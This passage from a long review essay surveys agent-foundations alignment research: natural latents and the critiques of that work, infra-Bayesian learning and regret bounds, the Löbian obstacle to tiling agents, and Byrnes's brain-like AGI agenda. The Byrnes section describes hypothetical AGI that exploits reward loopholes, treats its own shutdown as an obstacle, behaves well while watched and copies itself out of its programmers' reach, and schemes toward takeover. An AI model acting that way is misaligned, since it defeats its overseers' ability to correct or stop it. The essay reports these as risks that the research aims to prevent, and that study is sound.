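
But the majority side fails mediation badly, so it is not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, mostly about the exact bias, and the majority side accounts for less than one of those bits. Carol could use a finer summary, such as the share of heads in the first batch rounded to the nearest tenth. That reduces the mediation error from about 2.9 bits to 0.9, but it raises the redundancy error from 0.058 bits to about 0.46, because the batches can disagree near any of the ten boundaries between rounded values.

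No choice of rounding brings both errors close to zero. Longer batches make any given rounding easier to recover, but they also share finer detail about the bias, which the rounding leaves out. The errors shrink relative to the total information the batches share, but slowly, because quadrupling the batch length adds only about one bit to that total.

Dividing the 2,000 flips into two batches keeps the errors manageable, because the proven bounds get worse as the number of separate observations grows. Treating each flip as its own observation would give a much weaker result, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping data into a few large pieces.

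### A looser definition and the problems still open

The redundancy condition described so far is called deterministic because each observation must almost completely determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell earlier used a looser, stochastic condition, which requires only that X₂ gives almost no further information about the latent once an observer has seen X₁, and vice versa.

A reader suggested the temperature of a bathroom as an example of a stochastic natural latent that is not deterministic. The temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. An observer who has seen the mirror learns little more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still does not know the temperature. The example works only if the mirror and the skin change at nearly the same temperature. In that case there is also a deterministic natural latent, roughly whether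 the room is above or below that temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell wrote an earlier paper using the stochastic definition. The forum version of *Natural Latents* calls that paper "mediocre" because every guarantee in it came with a confusing caveat. They had kept this looser definition in case the stricter one fitted too few real systems.

In August 2025, they tried to remove this worry with *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They argued that any system with an approximate stochastic natural latent also has a deterministic one with comparable error. A step in the proof was invalid, and a year later Lorell published a computer-checked replacement with a much looser error bound. The theorem about Alice and Bob does not depend on either proof, but a tight bound would show that the stricter definition loses little generality.

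By the end of 2025, their main focus had moved beyond natural latents. *The Plan − 2025 Update* lists several things the theory cannot yet do. It can identify information that two parts of a system share, but explains little about how a mind would encode it. It might pick out pressure, volume and temperature as the right variables for a gas without giving the law that connects them. It also provides no efficient way to fill in realistic microscopic detail from a high-level summary.

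They are approaching these problems in two ways. One is to study physical systems, such as the gas, and work out which summaries of them are useful. The other is to train various neural networks on real-world data and look for regularities in how the networks represent it. Wentworth considers the second approach much less developed.

### Evidence from separately trained networks

Researchers have tested for years whether separately trained networks learn the same things, and the evidence is mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Language models of different sizes seem to develop the same kind of component for continuing repeated patterns. Wentworth and Lorell also cite a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues and the success of merging trained models as signs that modern networks largely converge.

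Other experiments found differences between networks. A 2014 study of convergence found that some features appeared in one network but not in others. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen found that copies of the language model BERT from different training runs generalised differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda reported in 2023 that networks learning a task from abstract algebra acquired different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and sequence of training data.

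These results bear on the broad hypothesis more than on the theorem. The successes show that networks can converge, but the networks usually have similar designs, training methods and data, any of which could explain the convergence. The failures do not refute the theorem, because it applies only to pairs of models that meet its conditions, and none of these experiments established whether the networks did.

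Wentworth and Lorell connect the theorem to convergence by arguing that systems have reasons to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it. It is also the largest variable recoverable from each observation alone, so a system that must cope with a faulty sensor has a reason to track it. They expect this of well-optimised systems but have not proved that training produces such latents. To test this directly, researchers could identify a natural latent in some data, train very different networks on that data, and check whether each one used it.

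Even then, it may not be clear why a network would learn one natural latent and not another. Adragna, a fellow at the agent foundations group Dovetail, points out that any collection of dogs contains a huge number of candidates. "Dog" may be a natural latent for the whole collection, but the dogs in every subset also share something. Ten dogs have 1,013 subsets of two or more, and an AI could not usefully have a concept for each.

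The hypothesis is also loosely worded. It covers "a wide variety" of minds, which allows many exceptions, so an experiment cannot count against it until its supporters say which minds they mean. A participant in the debate around *Abstractions are not Natural* asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if examples of systems that had failed to converge did not.

### The 2023 critique

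Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote the most thorough critique in 2023, after meeting Wentworth to check that they had understood him. They found the hypothesis plausible and formalised several of his proofs, but complained that he had proved much less than he had suggested in his optimistic writing.

Much of the mathematics then applied only to infinitely large systems, but real minds and environments are finite. Wentworth agreed with this objection and later admitted that finite systems had been harder than he expected. *Natural Latents* largely answers it with theorems that apply to finite sets of observations and have explicit error bounds. Wentworth also agreed that his results did not explain how minds encode abstractions, and that problem is still on his list.

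They disagreed more about the choice of variables. Which information seems redundant depends on how one divides a system into parts, and Chan, Lang and Jenner saw no reason for every mind to divide it the same way. Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred division, because causes act locally and distant patches of space are naturally separate. One critic answered that physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's position relative to it. That description is reasonable, but the centre of mass depends on every particle at once. *Natural Latents* does not settle the matter, because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on X₁ and X₂.

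The critics also worried that, nearly two years after announcing the project, Wentworth had run no major experiments on what he considered a largely empirical claim. He replied that he had done some simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and ran experiments only when they would give him information he needed. He thought the details he was still unsure about were the ones where it was hardest to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. That may be true, but it gave outsiders little reason to share his confidence. *Natural Latents* contains worked calculations but no experiments on trained networks, so this criticism still holds.

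Wentworth defended his informal style on similar grounds, saying that academics often add formal detail to make work defensible, even when it does not match reality, and that he was trying to find the right pieces quickly. The critics sympathised but thought that more precision would have helped him find them faster. Later events partly support the critics, since the work became much easier to assess once he and Lorell stated exact conditions and error bounds.

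One of the critics later stood by the objections but thought the critique had been less useful than he had hoped, partly because people now discussed natural abstractions much less. Another reader thought the agenda needed to draw more on learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from limited data and computing power, because a concept might exist in the world and still be too hard for any realistic mind to learn.

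Commenters on *The Plan − 2025 Update* objected that the concepts that matter most for alignment may be among the least natural. The concepts of love and humour may depend heavily on how human minds work, so an AI with a different design might never form them. Even if it did, engineers would still have to make it care about them. One commenter argued that human values are spread throughout the mind and that no small edit could give someone a new lifelong goal. Another replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't hold, which suggests that their planning machinery is easy to redirect, at least for short periods. Natural latents might help engineers find a concept, but they do not show how to build an AI whose goals are based on it.

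### An unusual method for a common question

Many mainstream researchers also want to know whether different networks learn the same features, so Wentworth and Lorell are unorthodox mainly in their approach. They put theory first because they believe engineers usually succeed by trial and error only after theorists have narrowed down what is worth trying. Even their work on neural networks is meant to uncover general laws of abstraction, while most alignment researchers study current models to make those models or their successors safer.

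The *Natural abstractions* entry in the 2025 Shallow Review estimates that the agenda has 1 to 10 full-time equivalents. The range is rough because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. The entry names Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat, and a spreadsheet version adds Fernando Rosas. Eisenstat has his own theory of concepts, called condensation, so some of the people counted are pursuing related theories and could not necessarily continue the work on natural latents.

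In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell thank the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for funding the work. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* shows how personal the Long-Term Future Fund's assessment could be. Oliver Habryka was evaluating Wentworth's application for funding to continue his research on natural abstractions, and perhaps to develop products that would test his ideas. Habryka arranged a written conversation about the research and published it so that others could learn from it.

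## The learning-theoretic agenda and tiling agents, two mathematical theories with a handful of researchers

The learning-theoretic agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, aims at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and the AIs they would want. She could use it to define what it means for an AI to be aligned with a person, work out what a training method has to achieve, and prove that a system trained that way has the right goals. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two minds that predict the same observations equally well, while Kosoy studies learners whose world is too complicated for them to predict that well.

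Abram Demski works on a related problem called tiling agents. He wants to know when an agent can trust a successor that reasons the way it does, so that a system that rewrites itself many times keeps its original goals.

Kosoy uses learning theory. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains why it might apply to alignment. An AI acting for a user has only partial information about the user's goals, the other people and AIs around it, and the world, so it has to learn about all of these while it acts. Kosoy and Pathak think existing learning theory is probably not enough, mainly because so much of it relies on an assumption called realizability.

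### A world larger than the learner

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each giving a probability to everything that might happen. It gives each hypothesis a prior probability, raises or lowers that probability as observations come in, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is somewhere on the learner's list. Most proofs that Bayesian learners eventually do well depend on this assumption.

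The assumption is almost certainly false for an agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any list containing an exact description of the world would be impossibly large, because computing what the world does takes far more power than the agent has. Brittany Gelb (2025) presents the same problem as the main motivation for Kosoy's approach in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*.

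Other agents cause problems even in a simple world. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy comes from a certain list. To do well against everything on the list, Alice may have to use a strategy that is not on it, which would make Bob's assumption about her false. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, and Kosoy and Pathak describe it as still open in general, despite some recent progress.

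A sequence of bits shows what can go wrong. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex for the learner to model. Suppose a Bayesian considers two hypotheses equally likely at the start:

- **A:** even bits are always 0, and each odd bit is 0 with probability 99 per cent.
- **B:** every bit is the toss of a fair coin.

If half of the odd bits are 1, then after 40 bits the data are about 100 million times more probable under B than under A. The learner becomes almost certain of B and treats the even bits as unpredictable, although all twenty so far have been 0. A was right about the even bits, but under Bayes' rule the probability of a hypothesis depends on all of its predictions, and A's bad predictions on the odd bits outweighed its good ones on the even bits.

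She could add a third hypothesis, with zeros in the even places and coin tosses in the odd ones. That would solve the problem in this case. But she would then be claiming to know the probabilities of a process she does not understand, and someone who understands it better could exploit her. Suppose a stranger offers her a bet before each odd bit and chooses which side she takes. The bet pays her 1.10 if she wins and costs her 1 if she loses. Under her model, each bet has an expected value of 0.05, so she accepts all of them. She expects to gain 25 over 500 odd bits, but if the stranger can predict the bits, she will lose 500.

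### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel to handle worlds missing from the learner's list of hypotheses. The introduction to their series of posts appeared in August 2020, according to LessWrong's *infra bayesianism* page. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and may leave parts of the world unspecified. In the bit example, one hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which the even bits are 0. It includes every possible distribution over the odd bits, without assigning probabilities to which one is right. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty.

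The agent judges each policy, meaning each complete plan for what to do in every situation, by its worst result over the set. If Ψ is the set of distributions, U the utility and π a policy, then the value of the policy is

V(π) = min { E[U | μ, π] : μ ∈ Ψ }

and the agent picks the policy with the highest V(π). When Ψ contains a single distribution, there is nothing to minimise over, and the agent maximises ordinary expected utility.

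Suppose the agent can guess each bit or skip it, earning 1 for a correct guess, losing 1 for a wrong guess and earning nothing for a skip. On even bits, guessing 0 always earns 1. On odd bits, a definite guess could be wrong every time, so in the worst case the agent does no better than skipping. It therefore guarantees itself 500 over 1,000 bits. It also declines all the stranger's bets, which means it would forgo an expected gain of 25 if the odd bits really were coin tosses.

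The agent can also learn which regularity holds. It might start with four hypotheses: the even bits are always 0, the even bits are always 1, and the same two for the odd bits. Each leaves the other half of the sequence open. The agent follows any hypothesis that has not yet failed and skips a bit when it has no hypothesis left for that position. If the even bits are always 0, the agent loses at most one guess on them and at most two on the odd bits, so it earns at least 496 of the 500 it would have been guaranteed had it known the rule from the start. It does not need to explain the odd bits to earn this, but if they happen to be 0 for a while, it collects those winnings as well.

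### Keeping to a plan after new evidence

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the player wins outright. Otherwise she has to name red or black, and wins if she is right. Before the draw, planning to say black is clearly better, because she then wins on any black or yellow ball, a 2/3 chance whatever the mixture. If she plans to say red, her chance could be as low as 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls.

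Now she learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates every distribution in her set by Bayes' rule, one of them gives black a probability of 0, so saying black has a worst-case value of 0, while saying red still has a worst-case value of 1/3. She switches to red, although her plan had already accounted for this news.

Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents the switch. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain that each distribution in the set has an extra number recording the value of the branches that the evidence has ruled out. A mixture with k black balls has 60 − k yellow ones, so its extra number is (60 − k)/90. Saying black is then worth k/90 + (60 − k)/90, which is 2/3 for every k, while saying red is worth as little as 1/3, so the player keeps to her plan. Without the rule,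 such reversals could happen at every step in reinforcement learning, where an agent makes long series of decisions.

### What the regret bounds say

Kosoy and her co-authors have proved most of their recent guarantees for bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees an outcome each time. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to every arm. An adversary secretly chooses one hypothesis at the start. In each round, the learner picks an arm, the adversary picks one of the distributions that the hypothesis assigns to that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it.

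Let V* be the reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee by always playing the best arm. The learner's regret over T rounds is

R(T) = T × V* − expected total reward

A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because its average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero. If regret is about √T, for example, the learner falls short by about 1,000 units of reward over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

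Comparing the learner with V* makes the target reachable. Theorists usually handle unrealizable problems by assuming nothing about the environment and comparing the learner with the best strategy in some class, which Kosoy and Pathak note often makes learning intractable. V* is easier to match because it reflects what someone could achieve knowing only which worst-case guarantees hold, rather than knowing in hindsight exactly what the adversary did.

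Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved a regret bound of order √T for a broad class of problems with linear structure. A year later, Appel and Kosoy improved how that bound depends on Z, the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, from Z² to Z. They also gave a general measure of how hard a class of robust problems is. Their upper and lower bounds on regret differ, but are close enough to determine which classes allow regret to grow as T raised to a power less than 1, provided the learner can estimate well enough.

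Their learner makes its estimates by simulating a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets odds on the next outcome so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. If the odds stray outside what the true hypothesis allows, its bettor profits reliably. That bettor can't win more than the total wealth, so the odds cannot stray far for long. Another bettor profits whenever the odds overstate the coming reward, which keeps the learner from being persistently optimistic.

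Appel and Kosoy also covered reinforcement learning in short episodes of H steps, where an agent moves through S states with A actions available. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), where T is now the number of episodes, and theirs is about H√(S³AT). The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes but much faster with the number of states. After adjusting for a difference in how the two bounds scale rewards, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new one is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions.

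None of the results up to 2025 guaranteed that the learner could run in reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found a case in which it can. They require the arms and the outcomes to fill Euclidean balls (solid spheres in any number of dimensions), the reward to be linear, and each hypothesis to be a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. The learner represents its current guess at those constraints as an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). It plays whichever arm looks best under that guess and enlarges the ellipsoid when the average outcomes are inconsistent with that guess. Each enlargement at least doubles a quantity that cannot grow very large, so the learner needs only about log T enlargements. Its regret is again about √T, and its running time is polynomial.

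Small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. Giving the set of arms flat faces also makes the problem NP-hard in general. In these cases, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis cannot find the best arm in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem where finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

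OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contributed one of the main steps. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a regret bound of T^(2/3) mostly by themselves, and the model improved it to √T when they gave it their accumulated notes. Over a million rounds, that lowers the bound from about 10,000 units of regret to about 1,000, again ignoring constants. A group this small presumably gains more from such help than a large department would.

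### What the bounds assume

The learner still needs the truth to be on its list, but only in the weaker sense that some hypothesis must allow everything the environment does. This is much easier to satisfy, since a hypothesis can leave any part of the environment unspecified. But a hypothesis that leaves too much open guarantees little. If the true hypothesis permits disasters whatever the agent does, V* is low, and an agent could have no regret even while the disasters happen.

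The bounds for bandits also require the constraints to cut through the set of possible outcomes at an angle that is not too shallow. When the constraints barely graze the set's edge, a tiny error in the learner's estimate can greatly change which outcomes that estimate allows, and the bound becomes very weak.

A more serious restriction for alignment is the assumption that mistakes have no lasting effects. Every round of a bandit offers the same guarantee as the last, and every episode in Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement learning starts afresh. An agent can therefore try a bad arm and learn from it without lasting harm. An AI that runs a power grid, or that might disempower its users, has options it can try only once. A learner that can discover such traps only by trying them cannot guarantee low regret.

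The learner also knows its reward function and can calculate its reward from what it observes. In alignment, nobody knows how to write down the reward. An agent with the wrong reward function and very low regret would pursue the wrong goal efficiently. To turn these bounds into an alignment guarantee, Kosoy would have to explain how an AI identifies a person as an agent, works out what that person wants and translates it into its own terms. She began part of this work in 2021 with infra-Bayesian physicalism, which includes a proposed definition of an agent, and Marcus Ogren wrote about a variant in 2025. The bandit theorems do not use infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy and Pathak call their result "a small step", which seems fair.

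### A first program

Until 2026 almost everyone working on infra-Bayesianism did theory. Aryal and colleagues then built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The team was fourteen participants and a mentor, Paul Rapoport, in SPAR, a programme that matches people new to AI safety with supervisors. Their agent can consider only a few hypotheses and handles only decisions without lasting state.

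In their most informative experiment, the agent chose between two arms, one that gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and one that did so 30 per cent of the time. The world could be safe or risky, and in a risky world the arm that gave rewards more often also occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated this as Knightian uncertainty and prepared for the worse case.

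When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior wrongly put the share at 1 per cent had a median regret of about 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. These figures imply that the typical misinformed Bayesian pulled the trapped arm more than 60 times and the infra-Bayesian once. But a Bayesian with the correct prior of 99 per cent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian had a median regret of 39.6 because it played the worse arm almost every time, while a Bayesian with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4.

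The method protects an agent whose prior is badly wrong, but it sacrifices a lot of reward when the prior is good. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad the worst case is and how far anyone can trust the prior. It could be reasonable for an AI that might cause an irreversible catastrophe. But a company would find it hard to sell an assistant that passes up most of the available reward to guard against the worst case.

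Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret in the experiment is still linear in time, whereas Kosoy and Appel's theorems give √T regret for the problems they cover. In another test, Aryal and colleagues made the range of possible payouts known and let an unknown process reset the payouts every round. The agent then chose one arm forever, even if the other kept paying more. That is correct under Knightian uncertainty, because an adversary could be using the higher payouts as bait, but it shows that the agent's behavior depends heavily on which facts the designer puts inside the set and which the agent can learn.

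### Trusting a successor

An agent's own successor may also be too complex for the agent to predict. If the successor is at least as capable, the agent cannot simulate everything it will do and must rely on general reasons to trust it. An agent design tiles if an agent built to that design approves of building another like it, and so on indefinitely, as identical tiles can cover a floor. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that a theorem of logic prevents the most natural design from tiling.

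Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, using some formal theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic. Write □P for the statement "T proves P". The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory, and it needs a proof that the successor will be safe. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b is safe, it needs the step

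□(b is safe) → b is safe

for every action that the successor might take. This looks harmless, because it only expresses confidence that the agent's own proofs are correct.

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves □P → P, meaning that P holds if T can prove it, then T proves P. If T is consistent, it therefore can't prove □P → P for every statement P. If it could, it would prove the implication for 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

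The proof uses three facts about T. If T proves something, it also proves that it does. T can follow a simple deduction inside □, so from □(P → Q) and □P it gets □Q. And T proves □P → □□P. Gödel's method of self-reference supplies a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. The argument then goes as follows:

1. T proves L → (□L → P), so by the first two facts it proves □L → (□□L → □P).
2. T also proves □L → □□L, and so it proves □L → □P.
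3. By assumption T proves □P → P, and so it proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also proves □L.
5. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

Under the Löbian obstacle, the agent can approve its successor's future actions only by proving each of them safe in advance. This approval is of little use, because the successor is needed largely for situations the agent could not work through in advance.

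The agent could use a stronger theory than its successor does. Let T₁ be T with an added axiom that everything T proves is true. An agent using T₁ can trust a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T₁. An agent that starts a hundred levels above T can hand over a hundred times before it runs out of weaker theories in the sequence. Each successor has to reason in a weaker theory than its parent, although a self-improving system ought to become better at reasoning.

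An agent could also settle for a high probability that its successor is safe. That avoids the demand for proof, but errors accumulate. If every handover independently carries a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survive 100 handovers is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves with each handover, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent. So an agent that reasons with probabilities needs grounds for expecting each successor to be much better at checking the next. Those grounds can't depend on the agent's trust in its own judgement, or the original difficulty returns in a new form.

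Arb Research describes the aim of current work on tiling as a theory that would let AI systems modify themselves while preserving their goals. It lists four outputs for 2025. Demski wrote *Understanding Trust* and *Communication & Trust*, and James Payor wrote *Working through a small tiling result*. In the fourth, a researcher known as beren treated alignment during repeated self-improvement as a problem in feedback control, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. This would be a considerable change of method, because a controller corrects errors as they appear and does not need prior proof that there will be none. It does need something that reliably detects errors, and a corrupted successor might fail to do so.

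### The distance from systems that people build

The obvious objection to both agendas is that companies are not building agents like these. A language model has no explicit list of hypotheses that it eliminates one by one, and it does not search for a proof before it acts. A theorem about a learner with an ellipsoid does not apply to a trained network unless someone shows that the network behaves like that learner. Aryal and colleagues, who are sympathetic, acknowledge that their agent cannot yet handle large hypothesis classes or the function approximation used in modern machine learning.

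Kosoy's reply relies partly on other people's work. She has argued that deep learning theory is making considerable progress and will probably be pretty good within a decade. If so, theorists could one day say what a given training method produces, and use a theory of agents to work out what it should produce. Appel and Kosoy also offer examples closer to engineering. The designer of a household robot can predict how objects move but not how people will react to the robot, and the designer of a self-driving car knows the laws of motion but not the habits of every driver. In both cases, the designer could put what she knows into the hypothesis and leave the rest open. Appel and Kosoy have not tested these examples on real robots or cars.

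The hardness results are also useful because they apply to neural networks. If no efficient learner can give a certain guarantee, no neural network can reliably give it efficiently, whatever its architecture. Impossibility results carry over to practice more easily than algorithms do, although real problems may be easier than the worst cases the proofs rely on.

The case for tiling is that a theory of trust should matter more as AI systems take over designing their successors. The design that people chose may by then be several generations out of date, but a result that held for any reasoner would still apply. The Löbian obstacle does not hold for every reasoner, because it affects only agents that require formal proof, and today's systems do not. That leaves the broader question of how a system can have good grounds for trusting something at least as clever as itself. For agents that reason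 less formally, nobody has an answer as precise as Löb's theorem.

The objection is mostly right about the present, since neither agenda has changed how anyone trains a model. It is a weaker argument for stopping the work, because Kosoy and Demski do not claim to be making current models safer. Outsiders can also judge Kosoy's agenda more easily than they could in 2021, when it consisted mainly of long forum posts. It now produces theorems in the standard terms of learning theory, and Appel and Kosoy's results appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory, one of the main academic meetings in the subject. Learning theorists can use or extend these results whatever they think about alignment.

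### Who does the work and who pays

Arb Research estimates that three full-time equivalents work on the learning-theoretic agenda and names Kosoy, Appel and Gergely Szücs. Pathak has since joined Kosoy's organisation, CORAL (Computational Rational Agents Laboratory). Kosoy came to the field from outside academia. When she was interviewed on the podcast AXRP in 2021, she had worked in software engineering for more than 15 years and had started on alignment about five years earlier. She was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that has since ended its agent-foundations research.

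The acknowledgements in her papers show how the funding changed. The institute, the Effective Ventures Foundation USA and a Hebrew University scholarship paid for the work on imprecise bandits in 2024. In 2025 the acknowledgements again listed the institute and Effective Ventures, along with the Survival and Flourishing Corporation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British state funder. By October 2026 they listed only ARIA and Coefficient Giving. Arb Research also names the UK's AI Security Institute among the agenda's funders. The work continued after its first institutional supporter stopped funding it, in part because a government agency had already begun to.

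Tiling has a much narrower base. Arb Research gives a range of 1 to 10 full-time equivalents but names only Demski and lists no funder. Payor and beren each contributed one item in 2025, so other people can do this kind of work, but Demski is the only person with more than one item on the list.

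## Brain-like AGI safety, one researcher's agenda for a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes also studies AI systems that nobody has built, in his case ones that learn like the human brain. He expects that someone will eventually work out how the brain learns, or reinvent something similar, and use it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this he means AI that can do whatever people and societies can do with their minds, such as inventing a science or running a company for years without help. He wants to work out how to give such a system good motives before anyone builds one.

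His premise has hardly changed since he took up the subject in 2019. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) attributes human intelligence mainly to one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He thinks this algorithm is more powerful than today's language models and that nobody yet understands it. Once somebody does, companies should find it easy to build impressive and profitable systems, as long as those systems are weak enough to control. Once they are too powerful to control, everyone's safety will depend on their goals. Byrnes expects them to scheme to take over the world unless somebody develops new techniques to prevent it.

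### A brain in two parts

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet written as software. A reinforcement learner gets its rewards from a piece of code called the reward function. A model-based learner also learns how the world responds to its actions, so it can plan. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays Go and Atari games, works this way. Byrnes believes aligning a brain-like AGI will be more like aligning programs such as MuZero than aligning language models.

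*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the series of 15 posts in which Byrnes sets out his model, divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, the cerebellum and the amygdala. Like an untrained neural network, it may have an elaborate structure, but it starts out knowing almost nothing. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify how it works, and it acts as the brain's reward function, making pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes holds that every human desire, even the desire for justice, comes from it directly or indirectly.

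A senior AI safety funder once told Byrnes that desires such as the desire for justice come purely from reason. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) gives several arguments against this. A copy of MuZero whose reward was always zero would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and social behaviour, and others that control aggression. Byrnes also cites David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The rodent evidence seems the most useful, though a parenting circuit in mice is very different from a human sense of justice.

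The steering subsystem cannot directly use the knowledge stored in the cortex, because that knowledge is a huge number of unlabelled patterns, and genes cannot specify in advance which pattern will come to represent a hot pan or a friend. *Big picture of motivation*, the sixth post in the series, describes learned predictors that connect the two subsystems. A short-term predictor learns to predict a signal, such as pain, a fraction of a second before it arrives. Each time its prediction is wrong, it adjusts to reduce the error.

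In a loop with the steering subsystem, such predictors can anticipate events that are further off. Byrnes relates this to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which each prediction moves towards the one that follows it. Suppose a child reaches for a hot pan, touches it and gets a reward of −10. Let V be the reward that the child's brain predicts at each step. If each update closes half of the gap, then

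new V(reach) = V(reach) + ½ × [V(touch) − V(reach)]

new V(touch) = V(touch) + ½ × [−10 − V(touch)]

Both values start at zero. After the first burn, V(touch) is −5 and V(reach) is still 0. After the second, V(touch) is −7.5 and V(reach) is −2.5, so reaching now predicts pain before the child has touched anything. In Byrnes's model, the predictors respond to thoughts as well as events, so even thinking about reaching for the pan feels bad, and the child drops the idea.

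### How a friend's distress could feel bad

Compassion is harder to explain, because the person who feels it isn't the one who gets hurt. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes an answer. Suppose Tom phones his friend Nora to tell her that he has burned his hand. In simplified form, the mechanism would work like this:

1. Nora has burned herself before, and one of her predictors has learned that thoughts of burns tend to come with pain. When she imagines Tom's hand, it produces a brief, weak pain signal.
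2. Her brainstem has innate detectors for human faces and voices. Another predictor has learned to anticipate those detectors, so it responds whenever she thinks about a person.
3. Her steering subsystem receives both signals at once. It has no access to the story about Tom, but a simple innate circuit can treat the combination as a sign that someone else is in pain.
4. If other signals mark this person as a friend, the circuit issues a negative reward, and the thought feels bad. The thought of driving Tom to hospital feels better, so she offers.

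For an enemy, the same circuit might issue a positive reward, and Byrnes calls it the compassion/spite circuit.

The pain signal in step 1 should not last by itself. Nora's own hand does not hurt during the call, so her predictor ought to learn that Tom's burns are no threat to her. Byrnes therefore rejects the idea that a brain gets empathy automatically by learning about its own pain. On his account, evolution had to build a circuit that uses the signal, and something has to stop ordinary learning from erasing it.

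The circuit is still a hypothesis. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes writes that he is trying to show what kinds of algorithm researchers should look for, not to give complete and accurate descriptions. Neuroscientists and psychologists also disagree about whether the cortex starts out blank. In what he admits is a caricature, Byrnes says that many researchers who build computer models of the brain think it does, while most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think it doesn't. If Pinker is right, some of what makes people kind could be built into the cortex, and a complete map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss it.

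### What to put in the reward function

Anyone who builds a brain-like AGI will have to write its reward function, and nobody knows what code would make the system care whether people live or die. Reinforcement learning researchers now train a program, see what it does, and if they dislike the result, turn it off, change something and try again. The program has often found a loophole in the reward function. Byrnes thinks loopholes are unavoidable because they don't differ in principle from the clever solutions designers hope for.

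Trial and error stops working when a system plans well enough to treat its own shutdown as an obstacle. The system might then behave well in front of its programmers while copying itself somewhere they can't reach. Before then, the programmers could see years of better demonstrations and rising profits without making any progress on alignment.

Language models seem to have escaped this problem to some extent. If a programmer asks one to remove the memory leaks from a file, it usually won't delete all the code. Byrnes thinks this is because language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, so they tend to do roughly what a person would. He thinks imitation also limits them, because a system that relies on it cannot work things out far beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner would not have this limit, but it would also lack the protection that imitation gives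 against solutions like deleting the code.

This leaves the two research problems of finding the circuits behind human social instincts and learning which reward functions produce which motives. Since at least 2022, Byrnes has had two rough plans for using the answers, and he sees serious flaws in both.

In one plan, designers give the AGI particular desires directly, such as wanting to obey the law or invent a better solar cell. But a brain-like system would keep learning, and as it met new situations and formed new concepts, a desire its designers gave it early on might come to mean something else.

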